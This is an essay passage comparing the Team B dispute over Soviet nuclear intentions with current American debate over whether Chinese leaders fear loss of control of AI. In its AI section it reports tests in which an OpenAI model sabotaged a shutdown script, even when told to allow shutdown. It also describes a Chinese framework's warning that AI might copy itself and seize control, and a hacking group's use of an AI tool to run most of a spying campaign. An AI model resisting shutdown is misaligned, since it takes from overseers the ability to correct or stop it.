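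Pipes also had reason to resent the Senate inquiry. No congressional committee called a member of Team B to testify, and Pipes reports that a retired CIA employee drafted the Senate intelligence committee's report. An early version questioned the Team B members' integrity, and the committee removed the personal attacks only after Pipes, Paul Nitze and Daniel Graham sent rebuttals. This bears on whether the committee treated Team B fairly, not on what Soviet leaders believed.

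Pipes thought the estimates written after 1976 were better in every respect because analysts had stopped mirror-imaging. He quoted Senator Moynihan's remark that the panel's view of Soviet aims had moved "from hearsay to respectability, if not orthodoxy". This is good evidence that the panel was influential but poor evidence of accuracy, since the estimates still exaggerated how fast Soviet intercontinental forces would modernise.

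Derek Leebaert went further than Pipes in *The Fifty-Year Wound* (2002), a history of the Cold War's costs to the United States. He admitted that Team B had made mistakes, but held that Russian sources had since proved it right on the key issues. That is hard to accept if those issues include whether Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war.

In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy reprinted excerpts from the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), using the text in the official history of American foreign policy. In its introduction, the institute praised the panel's warnings about method and said that some of the same faults still mar American assessments, but it did not argue that Soviet leaders had expected to win. The excerpts include a fallback claim that also looks wrong now. The panel wrote that if Moscow could not build a war-winning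 force, it would seek a large enough advantage to be "less deterred than we" from using nuclear weapons as a last resort. The Soviet officials whom Hines interviewed described leaders who were, if anything, more deterred than Washington realised.

On the other side, Garthoff rejected nearly all the panel's criticisms of the estimates. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official who wrote a history of the episode, also thought the panel's claims about weapons were wrong, and blamed it for helping to justify the large American build-up of the 1980s. The National Security Archive editors, William Burr and Svetlana Savranskaya, wrote that the interviews did not support Pipes's view that the better-prepared country could expect to win and remain a viable society. More precisely, the interviews are evidence against the claim that Soviet leaders believed this. Burr and Savranskaya did accept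 that Moscow had sought superiority.

Team B's defenders are therefore strongest on superiority and the agencies' methods, and its critics on victory and particular weapons. Much of the quarrel about whether "Team B was right" comes from asking for one verdict on all these claims. If one verdict is needed, the claim about victory should weigh most, because without it the panel would have been describing an ordinary, heavily armed rival.

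### Treating Soviet leaders as if they all agreed

Hines excused some of the analysts' mistakes, since they could not have known about things like Brezhnev's shaking hand. But he thought the evidence they did have should usually have left them uncertain. In his experience, people on both sides attacked anyone who pointed out ambiguities more fiercely than they attacked each other. He identified three habits that had made analysts overconfident.

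One mistake was to assume that Soviet leaders did not seriously disagree. At a meeting of the Defence Council, the top body for military policy, at Yalta in July 1969, Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that the Soviet Union needed missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate. The council agreed. Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, signed the decision and then obstructed it for years. He delayed stronger silos and mobile missiles while he bought large numbers of vulnerable missiles that would have been most useful in a first strike.

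An American analyst could find good evidence of either policy. An analyst who thought the leadership had a single view had to choose one policy and explain away evidence of the other as propaganda or unauthorised speculation. That suspicion had some basis, since Soviet propagandists did sometimes stage debates, but it let analysts accept the evidence they expected to find and discount the rest.

The Soviet arsenal of the early 1980s came from two camps that had been trying to stop each other. Grechko and the arms factories had left a huge stock of missiles, and his opponents had obtained hardened silos and mobile launchers. Together, these looked like the work of far-sighted planners who had spent twenty years preparing to fight and survive a nuclear war.

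Hines also criticised Harriet Fast Scott and William Scott, two American specialists on Soviet doctrine, for insisting that the military and the Party had never seriously differed. The Scotts listed the Party apparatus, the security services and the military as three powerful groups in the Soviet leadership. They did not list the arms industry separately, although Hines thought it was the most powerful group under Brezhnev.

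### Quoting the 1960s in the 1980s

Some analysts writing in the early 1980s also quoted Soviet statements from the 1950s and 1960s as current doctrine, without asking whether it had changed.

The date of a Soviet text on preemption matters because Soviet missiles became much faster to launch. Danilevich said that those of the 1960s needed five or six hours for fuelling and another two or three for attaching warheads. An American attack would probably have destroyed them before they could be fired in reply, so officers had a strong practical reason to favour preemption. By the mid-1970s, crews could launch some missiles about a minute after receiving the order. A passage from 1965 recommending preemption therefore partly reflected how slow the missiles were, and is much weaker evidence of Soviet intentions in 1980.

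Even a correctly dated text could mislead, because policy and equipment changed at different speeds. Soviet leaders accepted launch under attack in principle in 1969, but according to Hines their warning and command systems could not support it until 1979, and it probably did not become a formal option until at least 1981. A Soviet statement about launch under attack from 1970 would therefore have described something the leaders wanted but could not yet do.

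Hines thought old texts had one proper use, which was to disprove a claim that something was *never* true. One article from 1967 is enough to refute the claim that Soviet officers never thought nuclear weapons had a deterrent role, but showing what they thought in 1982 takes much more evidence.

### Arguing about Washington through Moscow

The third habit was the surrogate debate, in which Americans argued about their own strategy by making claims about Soviet strategy. According to Hines, officials who wanted the United States to be able to fight and survive a nuclear war found it awkward to say so. Saying so might have alarmed the public, and Moscow could have used their words as proof that American talk of deterrence was a lie. It was safer to say that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight such a war and that Washington had to respond.

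An unnamed senior American strategist admitted to Hines that he and others had used the image of tough-minded Soviet planners to embarrass "dreamers", colleagues who refused to think about what would happen if deterrence failed. The strategist had spent decades working on American strategy and helping to describe Soviet strategy in the intelligence estimates. He said his frustration with these colleagues had influenced, perhaps significantly, how enthusiastically he promoted that image.

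People who wanted the United States to rely on deterrence alone also tended to project their preferred strategy onto Moscow, concluding that it was mainly interested in deterrence and explaining the Soviet build-up as a response to American technology. But Hines was harder on the hawks. He thought that almost every element of the Soviet doctrine described by Team B could be read as advice to American planners, and that the people who complained most about mirror-imaging had themselves attributed to the Soviet Union the strategy they wanted for the United States.

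One anonymous admission can't prove how common this was, and Hines had lost bureaucratic battles to the people he was describing. But Pipes's own essay gives Hines some support. It opens with a remark by Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, that anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail in a war deserved impeachment, and then spends several pages criticising American scientists. A Soviet defence minister could have made Weinberger's remark, so much Soviet writing about victory may have had an innocent explanation.

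Pipes thought that questions about motive were irrelevant. He wrote that nobody would accuse a doctor who diagnosed a fatal illness of wishing the patient harm; one would ask whether the diagnosis was correct. He was right that a bad motive does not make a claim false. But a patient can get a second opinion, whereas most people who read about Team B in 1976 could not see its report or the intelligence behind it. They had to decide how much to trust the experts, so it was reasonable to ask about the experts' motives.

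One error, which had little to do with politics, was that each side seems to have assumed the other shared its standard for counting a missile silo as destroyed. American planners wanted damage that satellites could see, so they favoured explosions in the air that would wreck the silo's door. Soviet planners needed only to keep the missile from launching in time, and their tests had shown that explosions on the ground were better at this. Soviet analysts saw from satellite photographs that American silos stood rather close together with little cover, judged them easy to knock out, and concluded that Washington must intend to fire its missiles first. American analysts underestimated how worried Moscow was about its own silos. When the Soviets cut the time they needed to launch, many American analysts saw preparations for preemption, though the main purpose was to make retaliation possible.

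### How ten quotations can mislead

A Soviet prediction of victory could be weak evidence of what Soviet leaders believed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking there is a 20 percent chance that Soviet leaders expect to win a nuclear war. She then reads a prediction of victory in an officers' textbook. Such a text is 95 percent likely to appear if the leaders expect to win and 80 percent likely if they don't, because the Party requires officers to write confidently either way. Her estimate should therefore rise only to about 23 percent.

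In 100 such cases, the leaders would expect victory in 20, and the text would appear in 19 of those. It would also appear in 64 of the 80 cases in which they did not expect victory. The leaders would therefore expect victory in 19 of the 83 cases in which the text appears, so finding it should raise the analyst's estimate from 20 percent to 23 percent.

Now suppose she finds nine more texts like it and treats each as separate evidence. The odds that the leaders expect victory start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. As in the example of the hidden submarine-detection system, each text multiplies the odds by a ratio of two chances, here 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19.

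| Texts, treated as independent | Odds | Chance that leaders expect victory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20 percent |
| 1 | 0.30 | 23 percent |
| 10 | 1.39 | 58 percent |

Ten weak clues have made an unlikely idea probable. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the texts as independent, and they were not. Their authors followed the same Party line, and some wrote more than one of the texts. If the first text appeared only because of a rule that applied to all ten, the other nine add nothing and the estimate should stay at 23 percent. This mistake is easier to make when the quoted texts span several decades, because one inherited formula then looks like many separate findings.

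Pipes would have objected to the figure of 80 percent. Team B held that Communist rulers could not tell their own people things much different from what they meant. On that view, a government that did not expect victory would seldom publish such a text. If the chance of its doing so were only 10 percent, a single text would raise the estimate from 20 percent to 70 percent. Much of the dispute was about this chance, and Malenkov's fall is a good reason to think it was high.

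Doves could make the same mistake with reassuring speeches. Suppose leaders who do not expect to win a nuclear war have a 90 percent chance of giving a speech that calls it suicidal, and leaders who do expect to win have a 70 percent chance, since the speech is useful propaganda either way. One such speech should lower an analyst's estimate of the chance that the leaders expect victory from 20 percent to 16 percent. Ten speeches would lower it to 2 percent if the analyst wrongly treated them as independent.

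A secret study for the Politburo that found Soviet losses tolerable could have been stronger evidence than many textbooks. Suppose such a study were 40 percent likely to exist if the leaders expected victory and 5 percent likely if they did not. Finding it would raise the estimated probability that they expected victory from 20 percent to 67 percent. No such study has come to light, though the archives that might contain one are mostly closed.

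### Which evidence leaders and agencies notice

The calculation depends on people noticing the evidence and then adjusting their views. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist then at Princeton, tested whether they do in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2013 article in *International Security*. She compared three explanations of how governments judge an adversary's long-term political intentions. Observers might rely on actions that a government with hostile plans would be less willing to take, such as withdrawing from a foreign war. They might rely on military capabilities, or they might pay attention selectively, with politicians and intelligence agencies noticing different things.

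She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. Georgetown University's Institute for Women, Peace and Security summarizes *In the Eye of the Beholder* as finding strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two explanations.

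In this account, political leaders interpret an adversary through their existing opinions and their theories of how states behave. Leaders who start out hawkish are likely to dismiss a concession, even one that requires a real sacrifice, as a trick or a result of economic trouble. Leaders also give great weight to vivid information, especially their impressions of people they have met. Intelligence agencies concentrate on military inventories because they have built up expertise in assessing them.

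This helps to explain why Team B had a point about the agencies. The agencies had spent years learning to count and measure missiles, so they tried to infer intentions from what they knew best. Yarhi-Milo expected political leaders to be reluctant to rely on military manuals, which are abstract and dull compared with a conversation. Neither politicians nor most analysts were therefore inclined to look closely at the texts at the centre of the American dispute, which left more of the interpretation to the few people who did.

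Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo adds that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations. Brown and Schlesinger were sceptical of theirs, and by Hines's account this helped them. But such scepticism helps only when the leader's judgement is better than the analysis, and Hines thought that some of the less knowledgeable officials who followed them in the 1980s could not tell analysis from highly classified opinion. He also noticed that analysts tended, usually without realising it, to shape their conclusions to what they thought their superiors expected, so an official who listened to them might hear his own views repeated.

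Soviet leaders responded to personal contact in much the same way. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became Chief of the General Staff in 1984, told Hines that he had deeply distrusted American intentions until he met the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988. That meeting and later ones persuaded him that the chiefs were thoughtful and responsible. Yarhi-Milo did not try to judge whether such impressions are accurate. Akhromeev's probably was, but a meeting is limited evidence of intentions, since the generals who reassured him were also responsible for plans to fight a nuclear war, as he was.

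## Applying the Soviet case to Beijing and AI risk

Americans are now having a similar argument about whether Chinese leaders take seriously the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an advanced AI system. The answer affects policy much as it did in the 1970s. If Beijing fears this outcome, limits on dangerous AI could serve both governments. If it doesn't, its calls for limits may be an attempt to hold back a competitor that is ahead.

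### Who compares Beijing with Moscow

The bluntest comparison comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that reprinted parts of the Team B report in 2025. In July it published *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, in which Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants arms control for AI for two reasons. One is that Beijing "intends to cheat". American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, they write, while the Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China did. They call this the same dynamic as German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. The other is that China is behind in the most capable AI models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from anything that slowed everyone else down. They conclude that Washington should deny China advanced chips and move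 as fast as possible itself.

The Soviet record partly supports Dodge and Hochberg. Moscow ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and its foreign minister admitted in 1989 that a radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty. But it largely kept to the SALT I limits on missile launchers, which American satellites could count. This suggests that cheating depends a good deal on what the other side can see. They argue plausibly that AI would be very hard to inspect. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could find.

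They are less consistent about hardware. They say inspectors could not verify limits on computing power, but they also want export controls on advanced chips, which would require governments to know where the chips are. They admit existing controls leak, and cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. If governments learned to track chips well enough to keep them from China, they could probably use some of the same methods to check compliance with a treaty.

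Whether Beijing would cheat is a separate question from whether it fears losing control of AI, because a government can break a treaty about a danger it sincerely fears. Soviet leaders built the Krasnoyarsk radar during years when, on the later evidence, they did not expect to win a nuclear war. Dodge and Hochberg infer China's intentions from its conduct in trade, its hacking and its political system. China's 2025 plan for AI governance calls AI an "international public good" (text reproduced in Digital Watch, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), but they dismiss the plan as a way for Beijing to set the rules. Team B similarly inferred Soviet intentions from Russian history and the nature of the Soviet system.

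Oddly, Dodge and Hochberg take loss of control quite seriously. They describe tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got round the script in 7 of 100. The two writers warn that AI is developing "a mind of their own". But Chinese officials can read the same results, and the paper never considers that they might want limits because the results worry them too. (The authors disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the section that describes the tests.)

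Writers who favour talks draw a different lesson from the Cold War. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate SALT I, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023 that the superpowers had limited nuclear arms despite their rivalry, and that Washington and Beijing should start discussing AI. They acknowledged that AI would be harder to control, partly because private companies were developing it. Their argument assumes that both governments see a danger worth avoiding, but not that they trust each other.

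Former American officials gave a more practical reason for talks in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026). They thought that talks would teach Washington about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Dodge and Hochberg, however, believe that Cold War treaties limited what the United States could learn about Soviet weapons. The history supports the former officials, at least on learning what the other side believes. American negotiators heard the Soviet delegation call nuclear war suicidal in 1969, eight years before Richard Pipes's article, though many people in Washington did not believe it.

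Both camps argue mainly about whether treaties work. Few of these writers seem to cite Team B by name, and Dodge and Hochberg do not, although their institute had just reprinted the Team B report. What an adversary's leaders believed may get less attention because it is harder to establish than whether the adversary kept its promises.

### Four Chinese texts

The Soviet dispute showed that a quotation is weak evidence until one knows who wrote it, for whom and with what authority. Four recent Chinese texts are relevant to extreme AI risk.

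| Date | Text | Audience | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping's remarks to a Politburo study session | Party leaders, then the Chinese public | Party line |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Companies and regulators | Technical guidance, not law |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech to the World AI Conference | Foreign governments and the AI industry | Party line, for use abroad |
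| November 2026 | Xinhua's account of Xi's meeting with Trump | Washington and the public | Official version of what Xi said |

Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 is the most important of these. The German broadcaster DW reported that he was attending the conference for the first time. The premier, Li Qiang, had opened it the year before. In the official translation, *Full text: Keynote speech* (Xi, 2026), Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures to guard against loss of control (*fangfan shikong* in the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*; Xi, 2026).

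Xi was speaking largely to foreigners. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists organised at Stanford, described the conference as a crucial place for Beijing to pitch its own model of AI development amid rising tension with Washington. Xi celebrated the founding of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and promised developing countries 5,000 training places. He put economic growth first among his four proposals and risk second. He ended the passage on risk by objecting to countries that define national security too broadly, probably a complaint about American chip controls.

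The official translation is mostly sound, but *shikong* needs care. It is an everyday word for things getting out of hand, and can describe a car or a crowd. Xi applied it to the development of AI in general, so he may have meant that people could lose control of an AI system, or only that the industry could develop too fast for regulators to keep up. The Communist Party might also count chatbots that spread forbidden ideas as things getting out of hand. Xi's earlier call for human control makes it more likely, though not certain, that he meant losing control of an AI system.

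The other phrase concerns priorities. In the English version, Xi said that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In Chinese, he said that China gives *equal weight* to development and security. The English makes him sound more cautious than he was, whereas the Cold War translations made Moscow sound more aggressive.

Xi could have given most of this speech even if he were unconcerned about loss of control. He gives up nothing by calling for human control, which makes China look responsible and supports his argument that no single country should dominate AI. The sentence about guarding against *shikong* supports that argument less, so it is slightly better evidence that he is concerned.

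Xi's remarks at home are more telling. In April 2025 he told the Chinese Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he called for the same monitoring, early warning and emergency response that he recommended in Shanghai 15 months later. So he did not invent the list to impress foreigners. But state media published the Politburo remarks, so they were not private. And since much of the wording is the same, the two texts should count as little more than one piece of evidence, like the Soviet textbooks that repeated a single formula about victory.

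The technical text is more specific about the danger. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025 under the guidance of the internet regulator. The first edition, published a year earlier, had warned that a future AI system might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The second edition made preventing loss of control (*shikong*) a guiding principle. The translation of that term matters less here because the first edition's examples make it fairly clear what the committee meant.

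Specialists might have included these dangers in the framework even if China's leaders were unconcerned. Foreign experts list the same dangers, and naming a danger in a guidance document obliges nobody to spend money on it. But the framework was less useful as propaganda than a speech by Xi, and a committee working under a Party regulator would probably not have included an idea that the leadership considered absurd. In 1955 the Soviet Communist Party made it unsafe for officials to say that nuclear war would end civilisation, whereas Chinese officials today can safely say that AI might escape human control. This shows what the Chinese Party permits, but it is only weak evidence of what its leaders worry about.

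The framework discussed *shikong* ten months before Xi used the word in Shanghai. An official who repeats it now may simply be following him, so later examples will be weaker evidence than earlier ones.

The most recent text is Xinhua's account of Xi's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, which Guangming Online republished as Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". On the same day, in Xi (2026), *Full text: Remarks*, he told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that AI was an engine of growth and urged its broad application, without mentioning human control in that passage.

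Xi's choice to raise the danger with Trump does not help us tell whether his concern is sincere. Trump is the rival Xi would most like to slow down, but he is also the only other leader whose country could build the most dangerous systems, so Xi would have reason to raise it with him either way.

### The claim that China accepts more risk

Some American officials and analysts believe that China is more willing than the United States to take risks with military AI. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, kept hearing this in Washington and asked people in government and industry why they believed it. In the interview *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), he recalled them saying that China felt it had to catch up and would therefore cut corners on testing. None of them could point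 him to an official Chinese document or authoritative scholarship that supported this.

He then spent about six months reading what Chinese defence experts had written. He found roughly 250 papers from 2020 to 2022 through a keyword search of a large Chinese database, and read about 130 of them in full. Most came from journals run by the Chinese armed forces, military universities or state arms companies. The experts worried that AI systems were hard to explain, predict and control. They thought soldiers might not trust these systems, enemies might hack them, and unpredictable behaviour could cause an accident and set off conventional or nuclear escalation.

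They also doubted that China could build the systems it wanted. The Chinese armed forces have not fought a war in more than 40 years, so they have little combat data for training AI and depend on exercises. Some units still kept records on paper, and branches shared data poorly. Many of the authors believed that the United States was ahead, and some thought its lead was growing, while Americans worried that China was catching up. Bresnick called this mirror imaging, meaning that the two sides had the same fear. Team B had used the term in a different sense.

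Bresnick's finding suggests that people in Washington made the claim too confidently, but it does not prove the claim false. Governments rarely announce publicly that they will cut corners, so the lack of such an announcement is only weak evidence that China is careful. The articles he studied are also about weapons and battlefield software, not the general-purpose systems that worry most people who write about loss of control. Experts rather than leaders wrote them, and an expert who describes a shortage of data or sensors may be asking for a larger budget. The newest articles date from the end of 2022, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

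The Cold War offers some support for the idea that a country that is behind will take more risks, since slow, vulnerable missiles pushed Soviet officers towards striking first. But historians know this from those officers' testimony and the records of the missiles, whereas the people Bresnick questioned were inferring China's attitude from its position in the race.

Behaviour provides a little evidence. Dodge and Hochberg cite the AI company Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign against about 30 targets. The group was evidently willing to let an AI system act with little supervision. But the conduct of one team of hackers does not show how much risk the leadership would accept, especially with systems that could harm China.

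Bresnick recalled that people in Washington also repeated, without citations, an estimate that China spent about $100 billion a year on AI. When his colleagues investigated, they put the figure closer to $10 billion.

### The return of official talks

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, to discuss AI risk. Chow reports that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

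During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two leaders went further. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that they had set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. Both sides adopted "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House did not say what would count as an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported the agreement.

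Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would use the dialogue there to share methods of testing AI and create a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, the day after the meeting, he told an American television channel that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

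Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general call for human control but does not mention an agreement on military decisions or a session of the dialogue. Governments often leave things out of such accounts, so this does not mean that Bessent was wrong. But it is harder to hold a government to a promise that only the other side has announced. The recent détente was also fragile, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted new American restrictions on AI chips among the things that could undo it.

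Beijing's willingness to talk is weak evidence that it fears losing control of AI. The dialogue began as part of trade negotiations, with Bessent and Chinese trade officials in charge, and China may have wanted it partly to improve relations or to make its case on chips. It could also have agreed in order to learn how far ahead the Americans were.

We could learn more from the practical parts of the agreement. A government that reports a serious incident reveals that one of its systems has failed, and probably something about what the system could do. If Beijing used the channel to report an embarrassing failure that Washington had not discovered, this would be better evidence of concern than another speech about human control. Silence would be harder to interpret, because China might be hiding incidents, might have missed them, or might have had none worth reporting.

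A Chinese analyst would also have trouble judging Washington's views on AI. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, as Dodge and Hochberg recall. After the September agreement, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An analyst who collected remarks like these could conclude that American leaders were not worried about AI and that Bessent's interest in incidents was for show, while one who collected Bessent's remarks could conclude the opposite. Both would be assuming that a divided government had a single view, a mistake that misled many students of the Soviet Union.

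### Where the comparison breaks down

The Soviet and Chinese cases differ most in how much anyone knows about the danger. By the 1960s both superpowers had measured what nuclear explosions did to buildings, missiles and people. Soviet researchers could use such measurements to work out whether a war could be won, as they did in the Defence Ministry's 1968 study. A marshal who promised victory had to ignore those calculations or hope they were wrong.

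Nobody can do a similar calculation for loss of control. Researchers can measure how often a model resists shutdown in an artificial test, as Palisade did. But experts who accept the results disagree about how more capable systems would behave outside the laboratory. Some think loss of control could kill everyone, while others think it is unlikely or far off.

This makes it riskier to assume that Beijing shares one's own view. American doves of the 1970s often had poor evidence that Soviet leaders regarded nuclear war as unwinnable, but they turned out to be right, largely because the physics was the same in both countries. An American who is sure that any sensible leader must fear losing control of AI can't count on similar luck, since plenty of sensible Americans don't fear it. An American sceptic also can't assume that Xi is only pretending to fear it. Chinese leaders could sincerely hold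 either view, and which one they hold may depend on which scientists have briefed them.

Another difference is that Chinese leaders may not yet have decided what they think about losing control of AI. When Team B met in 1976, Soviet officers had been writing about nuclear war for more than twenty years and had a settled doctrine that analysts could argue about. Xi's language has become more pointed since April 2025, which could reflect growing concern, better speechwriters or the needs of diplomacy.

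If views in Beijing are still forming, evidence about them goes out of date faster. Analysts went wrong by quoting Soviet texts twenty years later, but a text about AI can be out of date after two or three years, and Bresnick's sample already is for some purposes. Unformed views are also easier to influence. American policy also affected Soviet views, as when Carter's targeting directive added to fears of a first strike. If Washington treats Chinese concern about AI as a trick, it could weaken the position of any officials in Beijing whose concern is sincere.

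Another difference is that commercial firms build the leading AI systems in both the United States and China, whereas the Soviet state owned every design bureau and missile factory. We therefore can't infer from a company's carelessness that its government is indifferent to the risks. When Anthropic found in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model could discover thousands of unknown software flaws, the company itself first decided who should have access. In China, DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download.

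American analysts were wrong to read the Soviet arms industry's whole output as the leaders' strategy, even though the state owned the industry. An analyst who counts Chinese models or data centres today could make the same error. But the Chinese government has plenty of power over its companies, so what it chooses not to restrain is also evidence. In Shanghai, Xi encouraged the industry to make its models open. This fits awkwardly with his demand for permanent human control, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. He may not take the danger seriously, or he may think today's models are not yet dangerous enough to matter.

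A leadership may also fear a technology and still race to build it. In the same speech, Xi called AI a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". American hawks of the 1970s were wrong to take the Soviet build-up as proof of a belief in victory. It would be a similar mistake to take China's rapid AI development as proof that it does not fear loss of control, since the American companies that warn about that danger are also building AI quickly.

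The comparison is imperfect, because a nuclear missile destroyed nothing until someone fired it. A Soviet leader who dreaded nuclear war could therefore order more missiles without contradicting himself. People who worry about loss of control think that building a sufficiently capable AI system could itself be catastrophic. A leader who agreed with them would have a much stronger reason to slow down than Brezhnev had.

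How much we can learn about Chinese leaders' fears from seeing China race therefore depends on what they expect to happen if it doesn't. Suppose an analyst sees a 50 percent chance that they fear losing control of AI, and thinks leaders without this fear would race 95 percent of the time. If frightened leaders would race 80 percent of the time, because they expect the Americans to build the same systems anyway, seeing China race should lower her estimate to about 46 percent. If frightened leaders would race only 40 percent of the time, her estimate should fall to about 30 percent. The 80 percent figure looks more realistic while American companies are ahead and speeding up, since pausing alone would leave China weaker and still exposed to the same danger.
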